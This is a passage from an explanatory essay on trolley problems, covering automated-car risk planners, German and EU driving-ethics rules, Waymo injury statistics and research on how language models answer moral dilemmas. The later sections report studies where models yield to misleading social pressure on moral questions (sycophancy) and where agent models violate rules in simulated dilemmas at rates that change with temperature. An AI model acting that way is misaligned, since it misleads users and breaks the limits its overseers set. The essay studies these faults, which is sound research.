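w_B (J_B − J_R) + w_E J_E + w_M J_M.

The responsibility discount can never reach 100%, so the planner always gives some weight to a jaywalker's safety. This only partly answers Jaques's complaint about a death penalty for jaywalking, because the jaywalker's life still counts for less. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that someone who carelessly runs into the road differs from someone fleeing an attacker, and that software may not be able to tell them apart. The planner also applies a small discount to everyone in a motor vehicle, because heavy vehicles create most of the danger on the road.

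### Choosing the weights

The formula does not determine how much each principle should count. In the example of the cyclist and the lorry, the average risk is 5 at a distance of 1.2 metres and 5.5 at 1.4 metres. The difference between the two people's risks is 6 at 1.2 metres and 1 at 1.4 metres. Suppose nobody is at fault. The principle about the worst-off makes no difference here, because the car could hit the cyclist at either distance. The car therefore prefers 1.4 metres when

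5.5 w_B + w_E < 5 w_B + 6 w_E,

which means when w_E is more than a tenth of w_B. An engineer who raised the weight on equality from 5% to 15% of the weight on average risk would move the car 20 centimetres towards the lorry. That would save two cyclists and kill three more passengers per billion passes.

Geisslinger and colleagues gave all the principles equal weight in their tests, purely as an example. They think society should agree on the real weights and on the maximum acceptable risk, although they also consider letting individual users choose. Letting users choose could be a mistake, because the person choosing would be inside the car and the cyclist would have no say. Still, users might be less selfish than this suggests, since Krügel and Uhl found that participants were willing to accept some risk to protect other road users.

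The Munich team compared their ethical planner with a selfish one that accounted for only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. They ran all three through 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. Both planners that accounted for risk reduced it for everyone. The ethical planner kept the car's own risk close to the selfish planner's and imposed much less risk on others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. They still faced higher risks than people in vehicles because a collision hurts them more.

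However, these were estimates from the planner's own model. When Geisslinger and colleagues added up the harm in the simulated crashes, the ethical and selfish planners had caused similar amounts to other road users. The researchers attribute the discrepancy to inaccuracies in the model and the small number of crashes. They also left the responsibility principle out of the tests because the simulated road users did not react to the car. The simulations are therefore good evidence that the planner distributes predicted risk as intended, but little evidence of how many injuries it would prevent.

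Engineers are still working out whose risk a planner should minimise. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes a planner that can switch between the perspectives of all road users.

### German and European rules

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed a commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and car industry executives, chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) issued 20 rules. Under the fifth, manufacturers should prevent dilemmas from arising, for example by restricting cars to traffic they can handle. If harm is unavoidable, the rules give protecting human life priority over protecting animals or property.

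The commission doubted that anyone could program an unquestionable answer to a choice between one life and another. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several others has acted unlawfully, but a court may find the driver not to blame. The court makes that judgement afterwards, knowing the circumstances, and the commission did not think programmers could turn it into a rule in advance.

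Rule 9 forbids any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental condition. It also forbids "offsetting" victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". People who create traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people, so a car should not save its passengers by driving into someone outside a café.

The ban on offsetting and the permission to reduce injuries seem to conflict. The commission explains that programmers do not know who the victims will be. If a program lowers everyone's risk equally, it is in everyone's interest, including those who later die, just as a vaccination programme is even though it harms a few people. The commission still refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. Its members could not agree about cases in which all the potential victims are already in danger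 and the car can only reduce the number of deaths.

The condition that everyone's risk must fall equally is very strict. Better brakes might come close to meeting it, but in the example of the cyclist and the lorry, every change in the car's position makes one person safer and the other less safe. Someone who cycles as often as they ride in cars would be safest if every car kept 1.2 metres from cyclists, while someone who only cycles would be safer at 1.6 metres.

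*How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) explains that Germany's 2021 law on driverless vehicles requires an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. The system must give human life the highest priority and must not weigh lives by personal characteristics. But the law neither forbids nor requires sacrificing fewer people to save more, so it does not determine what a car should do if it must hit either five people or one.

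A 2022 ordinance added what lawyers call the "Mercedes rule", after a Mercedes representative said that the company's cars would put their occupants first. If a car can protect its occupants only by endangering other people's lives, it must not treat protecting those people as less important. The rule does not cover a smaller form of favouritism, in which a car always passes close to cyclists to stay clear of lorries and so favours its occupants without any emergency. The ordinance, *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), applies to driverless vehicles in defined operating areas, and a law of May 2026 amended it.

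Kirchmair thinks the law should decide whether automated vehicles save the greater number of people, because companies have no right to make such decisions. He argues that the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights does not prohibit programming cars to do this, and that the state's duty to protect life may support it. He also cites surveys in which most people want cars programmed this way, though he accepts that surveys alone cannot determine the rule. Most German legal scholars disagree with him, because they interpret the guarantee of human dignity in Germany's constitution as a strict ban on weighing lives against each other.

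The United States took a less prescriptive approach. In *Risk Management* (2017), Goodall notes that the 2016 federal guidelines asked developers to consider ethics but the 2017 version dropped the request. He expected the industry to set any specific standards itself.

An expert group advising the European Commission published its recommendations in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020). A presentation by group member Mladenović, *EU Commission Expert Group to advise on specific ethical issues* (2021), lists reducing physical harm as the first recommendation, followed by designs that prevent misuse and standards for testing on open roads. Geisslinger and colleagues report that the group regarded dilemmas as a limiting case of risk management. On this view, a car facing a trolley-like crash has almost no options left, but the principles that governed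 its earlier choices still apply.

The group also wanted pedestrians and cyclists to have protection similar to that of other road users. In the cyclist example, this favours 1.4 metres over 1.2, even though one more person dies per billion passes. A regulator who accepted the recommendation would have a reason to give equality more weight, but would still have to decide how many extra deaths it justifies.

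### What driverless cars have hit

Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar streets. By this measure, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death, which works out to about three serious crashes instead of 58.

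| Type of crash causing an injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Involving a motorcycle | 43 | 8 |

Goodall discusses Patrick Lin's worry that driverless cars might reduce deaths overall while making the roads more dangerous for one group, such as cyclists. So far Waymo's cars have injured far fewer pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists than human drivers would have, so they have not made the roads more dangerous for any of these groups.

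Waymo made the comparison itself, although it used crash reports that federal rules require. The human figures come from police records, which miss many crashes, so Waymo estimated how many injuries were missing. It made no such correction for serious crashes, which probably makes its advantage there look smaller than it is. Analysts caution that the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

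The data are less informative about deaths, which are much rarer than injuries. In 2014 Goodall calculated that an automated car would have to travel 482 million kilometres without a fatal crash before anyone could be 99% confident that its fatal crash rate was lower than a human driver's. Waymo's total is about 437 million kilometres, so even a record with no deaths would not yet meet that standard.

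Unlike the bystander in Switch, the car in Tempe did not have to choose between victims, and Waymo's data contain little evidence of such choices. In nearly half of the company's injury crashes, one vehicle hit another from behind. But Waymo's categories, which are based on what collided, don't show what else the car could have hit, so the data could still include a trolley case.

Waymo's crash figures limit how often a trolley case can have ended in serious injury or death. Even if all three of its serious crashes had been trolley cases, there would have been one for every 90 million miles driven. At that rate, someone who drove 10,000 miles a year would have one about every 9,000 years.

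Rare events add up across a whole country. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, according to a figure Goodall cites. If every car had serious crashes at Waymo's rate, there would be about 33,000 a year. Nobody has published a count of how many such crashes involve a choice between victims, but if we guess one in a thousand, the car's settings would determine who was hurt in about 33 crashes a year.

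Investigators could replace that guess with a count if manufacturers had to save the risk estimates their automated cars make. A planner like the one from Munich estimates the risks of every trajectory it considers, including those it rejects. The German commission wanted an independent public agency to study crashes involving automated vehicles, and that agency could use the saved estimates to count how often every path still open to a car led towards somebody.

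## Trolley cases as tests of language models

The Munich planner's moral priorities are four weights that an engineer can read and change. A language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text how to write answers, has no such list. Any priorities it has are spread across billions of learned numbers, called parameters, so researchers usually look for them by asking the model questions, many of which are trolley cases.

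### Agreement with the public

In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Kazuhiro Takemoto put Moral Machine dilemmas to 75 configurations of language models, ranging from 270 million parameters to about a trillion. Most judged 10,000 generated dilemmas, but models that reason at length before answering judged 5,000 because they are slower. Takemoto used the answers to estimate nine preferences for each model, such as how strongly it favoured the young over the old or humans over pets, and compared them with the same nine estimates for users of the Moral Machine website. The distance D between a model and the users is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their estimates.

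Larger models gave answers closer to the public's. The distance D fell roughly in proportion to S^−0.10, where S is the number of parameters, so a model ten times as large was about 21% closer (10^−0.10 ≈ 0.79). At that rate, halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times as large (2^10 = 1,024). Reasoning before answering also brought models closer, especially small ones. Size explained only half of the variation in D, and Takemoto had to rely on published estimates of commercial models' sizes.

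A smaller distance is not always an improvement. A model that ignored fitness and social status, as most people say they want cars to do, would be further from the Moral Machine's users, whose forced choices favoured the fit and the high-status. The single number also doesn't show which preferences a model differs on. For example, a model that differs from the public by 0.3 on one preference is as far away as one that differs by 0.1 on all nine.

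Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Pull or Not to Pull?*, gave 14 models 27 stranger scenarios from *Absurd Trolley Problems*, an online game in which players can, for example, save five people by destroying the Mona Lisa. Players had cast 15.3 million votes on the standard version of Switch and 6.9 million on the last scenario. Each model had to answer yes or no and explain its answer under ten different instructions, such as to reason as a utilitarian or to put family first.

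Without any moral instruction, the models pulled the lever 66% of the time. Telling them to be utilitarian raised this to 82%, and telling them to be loyal to their families lowered it to 31%. Deontological instructions produced the most contradictions, with 14% of explanations failing to support the model's answer.

The best-matching models agreed with the majority of players only 59% of the time. A program that always pulled the lever would have done about as well, because the majority of players chose to pull it in at least 16 of the 27 scenarios (59%). Every model said it would sacrifice itself for the five, but only 38% of players would, according to the listed votes (elsewhere the paper gives 82%). This disagreement is easy to explain, because a model gives up nothing by saying it would sacrifice itself.

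### Cases the models have read about

A model that agrees with most people about both Switch and Footbridge may have weighed the considerations that matter, or it may have learned what people usually say about these two cases, which philosophers and their students have discussed at length online. Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and their colleagues argue in *Nature* (2026) that testers need both confirming and adversarial evaluations before they attribute moral competence to a model. Their co-author Joshua May told his university's news service, UAB Reporter (2026), that moral performance is giving appropriate answers, and that moral competence also requires giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate.

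The *Nature* article recommends questions that no model has seen, designed so that a model that guesses the expected answer will be wrong. One of its examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

New questions are hard to write. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) took posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had a model rewrite them in neutral language. The researchers then asked the model three times whether each rewritten post came from that forum, and kept only the 7.2% that it never identified. The model probably guessed in some cases, since a quarrel between relatives is typical of the forum. Still, removing a few telltale phrases clearly did not make most of the posts look new.

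Takemoto generated the Moral Machine dilemmas by combining factors at random, so the models are unlikely to have memorised particular ones. But they could have learned the survey's widely reported results, including that people prefer to spare the young. This would not undermine a test of whether a model can identify what the public prefers, but the model's answers are poor evidence that it would act on those preferences.

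### The same case in different words

In 2025 Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before answering, gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, which does not. They named the trolley problem without describing it and asked, "Should I pull the lever?" In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), Himmelreich repeated the experiment with four models and several wordings. The table shows how often each model endorsed killing one person to save five when the question only named the case and when it described the case.

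| Model | Switch, named | Switch, described | Footbridge, named | Footbridge, described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 7% | 0% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100% | 100% | 2% | 71% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86% | 94% | 5% | 43% |

GPT-4o's 14% does not reflect a reluctance to kill, because the model refused or gave no clear answer 69% of the time when the question only named the case. Nine days earlier, the same version of GPT-4o had said yes to the same question 30% of the time. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI had changed something in the systems around the model, such as its safety filters. Testers who each tried one wording on one day could have reached very different conclusions about how GPT-4o answers Switch.

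Himmelreich also asked whether the act was "morally permissible", and GPT-4o-mini then approved of pushing the man 92% of the time. This is a different question, because someone can think an act is permissible and still advise against it without contradiction, but Himmelreich treats it as another way of measuring the same disposition. GPT-4o-mini may also just tend to answer "yes", since it said yes to Switch even when Himmelreich reversed what "yes" and "no" meant.

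Models' verdicts on everyday dilemmas also depend on how the dilemma is presented. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 posts from the same Reddit forum, along with altered versions of each. Small edits, such as changing the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts. That is hardly more than noise, because the models gave inconsistent verdicts on 4% to 13% of posts when nothing had changed. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%. The format of the question mattered more. The researchers asked for a verdict and then an explanation, or the reverse, or gave no instructions, and a model reached the same verdict under all three formats only 35.7% of the time.

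These figures slightly exaggerate the instability. The models chose from five verdicts, and a move from "the other person is at fault" to "nobody is at fault" counts as a change even though the narrator is innocent either way. A new point of view can also alter how a reader understands a quarrel. But two reviewers found the central conflict intact in all 100 altered posts they checked, so much of the effect must come from how the story is told.

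Irrelevant additions to a dilemma can also change a model's judgement. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) describes tests that place an unrelated incident before a dilemma and join the two with the word "Later". Zhu and Lazar (2026) write in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that such additions can shift judgements by more than 30%, even when one option is clearly better.

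### Following the user's suggestion

Models also tend to agree with the people they are talking to, a fault researchers call sycophancy. Kim and Flanigan (2026) tested a related weakness in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*. They told nine models that experts or a majority favoured a particular answer, without giving a reason. Half of these nudges pointed towards the answer the benchmark counted as correct, and half pointed away from it.

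| Questions | Wrong answers corrected after a helpful nudge | Right answers abandoned after a misleading nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 40.2% | 31.8% |
| Moral | 36.8% | 37.1% |

The models followed good suggestions more often than bad ones on factual questions, but followed both equally often on moral questions. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models cannot distinguish good moral pressure from bad.

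One difficulty with this conclusion is that, before any nudge, the models chose the benchmark's answer to the moral questions 50.3% of the time, about what random guessing between two options would produce. If a model's answers are unrelated to what the benchmark counts as correct, it will follow nudges in both directions equally often. The fault could even lie with the benchmark or its format, since the pattern persisted on questions where at least seven of the nine models had agreed with one another. The experiment does establish that many models will change a moral answer because somebody claims that experts disagree. How often they do so varies widely. Misleading nudges changed 13% of GPT-4o's correct moral answers and 68% of GPT-4o-mini's.

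Companies have since released much stronger models than most of these studies tested, so the percentages may not apply to the models people use today. Tests of any model still need to vary the wording and the pressure.

### What a model says and what it does

In the experiment with mice, students' answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict whether they pressed the button. A similar gap between answers and actions could be more serious in a language model that works as an agent, sending emails, running programs or spending money instead of just giving advice.

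Zhang and colleagues turned Oriel FeldmanHall's experiment with money and electric shocks into a text-based task for 11 models. In the simplest version, the researchers describe the situation to a model and ask what it would do. In the longer versions, the model repeatedly decides how much of its money to spend on reducing another person's next shock.

The models kept an average of £0.36 for themselves when asked once, and £7.28 when they had to decide trial by trial. The amount GPT-4o kept rose from nothing to £8.14, while the two largest Qwen models kept nothing in any version. In the last version, the models also read how the other person's hand moved after each shock, and the average fell to £4.86. People in the original experiment instead kept more money as the situation became more real.

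The question changed along with the task, so the difference between £0.36 and £7.28 may not reflect a gap between what models say and what they do. The question for the single choice was "What would you choose to do?", while the repeated choices required a model to say how much to spend. Having to give a number may itself encourage compromise. All the shocks were also fictional, and a model might recognise this. The study is better evidence that one answer does not predict a series of decisions than that models behave worse when the stakes are real.

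Models' explanations of their choices are not a reliable guide either. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) scored explanations from 13 models on Kohlberg's six-stage scale, on which Amy scored below Jake. Nearly all the explanations reached the top two stages, regardless of model size, and some models gave explanations that did not fit the action they chose. The scale does not measure much in language models, since even a small one can reach the top by using the right vocabulary, though it may still measure something in children like Amy and Jake.

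*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) tested nine of the strongest models as agents in three simulated dilemmas. Changing only the temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, shifted the rate of violations by up to 48 percentage points. The same model can therefore be fairly safe in one company's product and much less safe in another's, and a trolley test run at a single temperature would not show the difference.

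### Scoring the reasoning

*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 evaluations of models' moral abilities published between 2020 and 2025. All but one scored verdicts, and 37 used artificial dilemmas. Only three tested whether a model recognises that it needs more information, and only one made the model pick out the morally relevant facts from a raw stream of events.

Trolley cases cannot test whether a model can pick out the relevant facts, because whoever wrote the case has already selected them. *Discerning What Matters*, by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, found that models generally did better than untrained people on standard cases of this kind. When the researchers buried the relevant facts among irrelevant details, several models did worse than people.

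*MOREBENCH* (2025) scores how a model reasons about 1,000 dilemmas that are more realistic than trolley cases. In one, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal as a kindness, and the user asks whether to eat it anyway. In others, the model itself has to act, for instance as a research agent that could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules. Experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good answers, such as naming everyone affected, and weighted each by importance.

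The researchers asked experts to write strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the cases, to check that the scoring did not favour particular verdicts. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, so strong arguments scored about the same on either side. Because these averages are low, a model with a middling score may be reasoning about as well as a philosopher limited to 500 words. Models mostly avoided harmful advice, but met fewer than half of the criteria for weighing considerations.

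Zhu and Lazar think these results underrate the models, because the models' essays, which naturally leave things out, were compared with philosophers' lists of criteria. When Zhu and Lazar asked three leading models to list criteria too, the lists covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the philosophers' criteria, compared with about 70% for the essays. This correction is fair, but it mostly concerns noticing considerations. A model with only three billion parameters covered 81.2%, which suggests that listing what might matter is now easy. Deciding how much each consideration matters is harder, both in Switch and at a friend's dinner table.

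Other researchers test whether a model can defend its answer. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) proposes asking a model for verdicts on 200 ambiguous dilemmas, following each verdict with critical questions suited to the kind of argument it gave, and scoring its replies. Someone who has only memorised the usual verdict on Footbridge would probably struggle to explain why Loop is different, but a model trained on Thomson's work might be able to explain it.

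*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) gives credit for answers that find a compromise or reframe the problem, which Kohlberg's interviewer treated as evasion. GPT-5's compromises scored much higher than human ones for combining the competing values (95.5 against 73.8), but only slightly higher for whether the people involved would plausibly cooperate (78.3 against 75.5).

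### What developers ask of their models

Most trolley tests forbid the caution that developers want from a model in a real emergency. Ding and colleagues, for example, instructed models to answer "without evasion". Anthropic's constitution, a document published in January 2026 that describes how its Claude models should think and behave, gives several reasons for caution that do not apply to the bystander in Switch. Claude often cannot verify who it is talking to or see the wider situation. It may be unable to stop and consult a colleague, and people invent contexts to trick it into causing harm. Every copy of a model has the same parameters, so a mistake in one conversation is likely to recur in many others.

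For requests that might be dangerous, the constitution recommends imagining everyone who could plausibly send the same message and asking which response would be best as a policy. Jaques reasons similarly about cars. Suppose an agent doing a company's accounts finds apparent proof of fraud and could freeze the suspect's bank account. If the proof is genuine in one case out of 50, an agent that always freezes the account will stop 20 frauds in 1,000 such cases and freeze the accounts of 980 innocent people. The constitution favors Claude raising its concerns or declining to continue over taking drastic action on its own. In Switch, the bystander can't raise concerns and can decline only by leaving the switch alone.

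The constitution also contains a few absolute prohibitions, for example on helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties. These limit what Claude itself does and do not require it to prevent such attacks by any means. Foot would have called this a strict negative duty without an equally strict positive one. It also protects against the villain she worried about, who threatens to do something worse unless others do the wrong he demands.

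OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, applies similar caution to ordinary work. Under its 2025 versions, a model should weigh the drawbacks of guessing what a user means against those of asking, and avoid misunderstandings with irreversible effects. A yes-or-no trolley test would count a clarifying question as a failure to answer.

*Governing AI through character*, a sociological study of Anthropic's public texts, objects that these texts turn people's moral disagreements into portable principles, labels and scores. The company then decides which of Claude's disagreements count as conscientious refusal and which count as misalignment. Khader makes a similar complaint about whoever frames a problem. A company has to write some guidance, but it could let more of the people affected help.

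Caution is not the right response to every hypothetical question. A philosophy student who asks about Switch has stipulated the facts, so a model that asks whether the trolley has a horn is being unhelpful. Himmelreich does not count GPT-4o's refusals as a moral stance, noting that it often went on to discuss the dilemma at length. A model needs to recognise whether someone is asking about an invented case or a real one, and a test that contains only invented cases cannot measure that skill.

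### What trolley cases can still detect

Testers can find inconsistency in a model's answers without knowing which answer is right. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) includes ten scenarios that each appear in two equivalent wordings, and ten more that vary details such as nationality, religion or age. Suppose a model turns the trolley onto a Canadian in 60 runs out of 100 and onto a Brazilian in 90. That difference is far too large to be chance, and it is a fault whether or not turning the trolley is permissible. The simple case helps here because little besides nationality could explain the difference.

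The experiments on wording suggest that a tester should ask about the Canadian and the Brazilian on the same day, in several wordings, and measure how often the model's answer to the same question changes. If it changes 10% of the time, a few different verdicts after swapping the nationalities are no evidence of bias.

Testing for consistency isn't enough, since a model that answers yes to everything will treat Canadians and Brazilians alike. Testers also need changes to the cases that should make a difference, and philosophers have been collecting these for half a century. For example, a model that would turn the trolley in Switch could next be given Thomson's version with the mayor. It might reasonably still turn the trolley, but its explanation should mention the mayor's promise.
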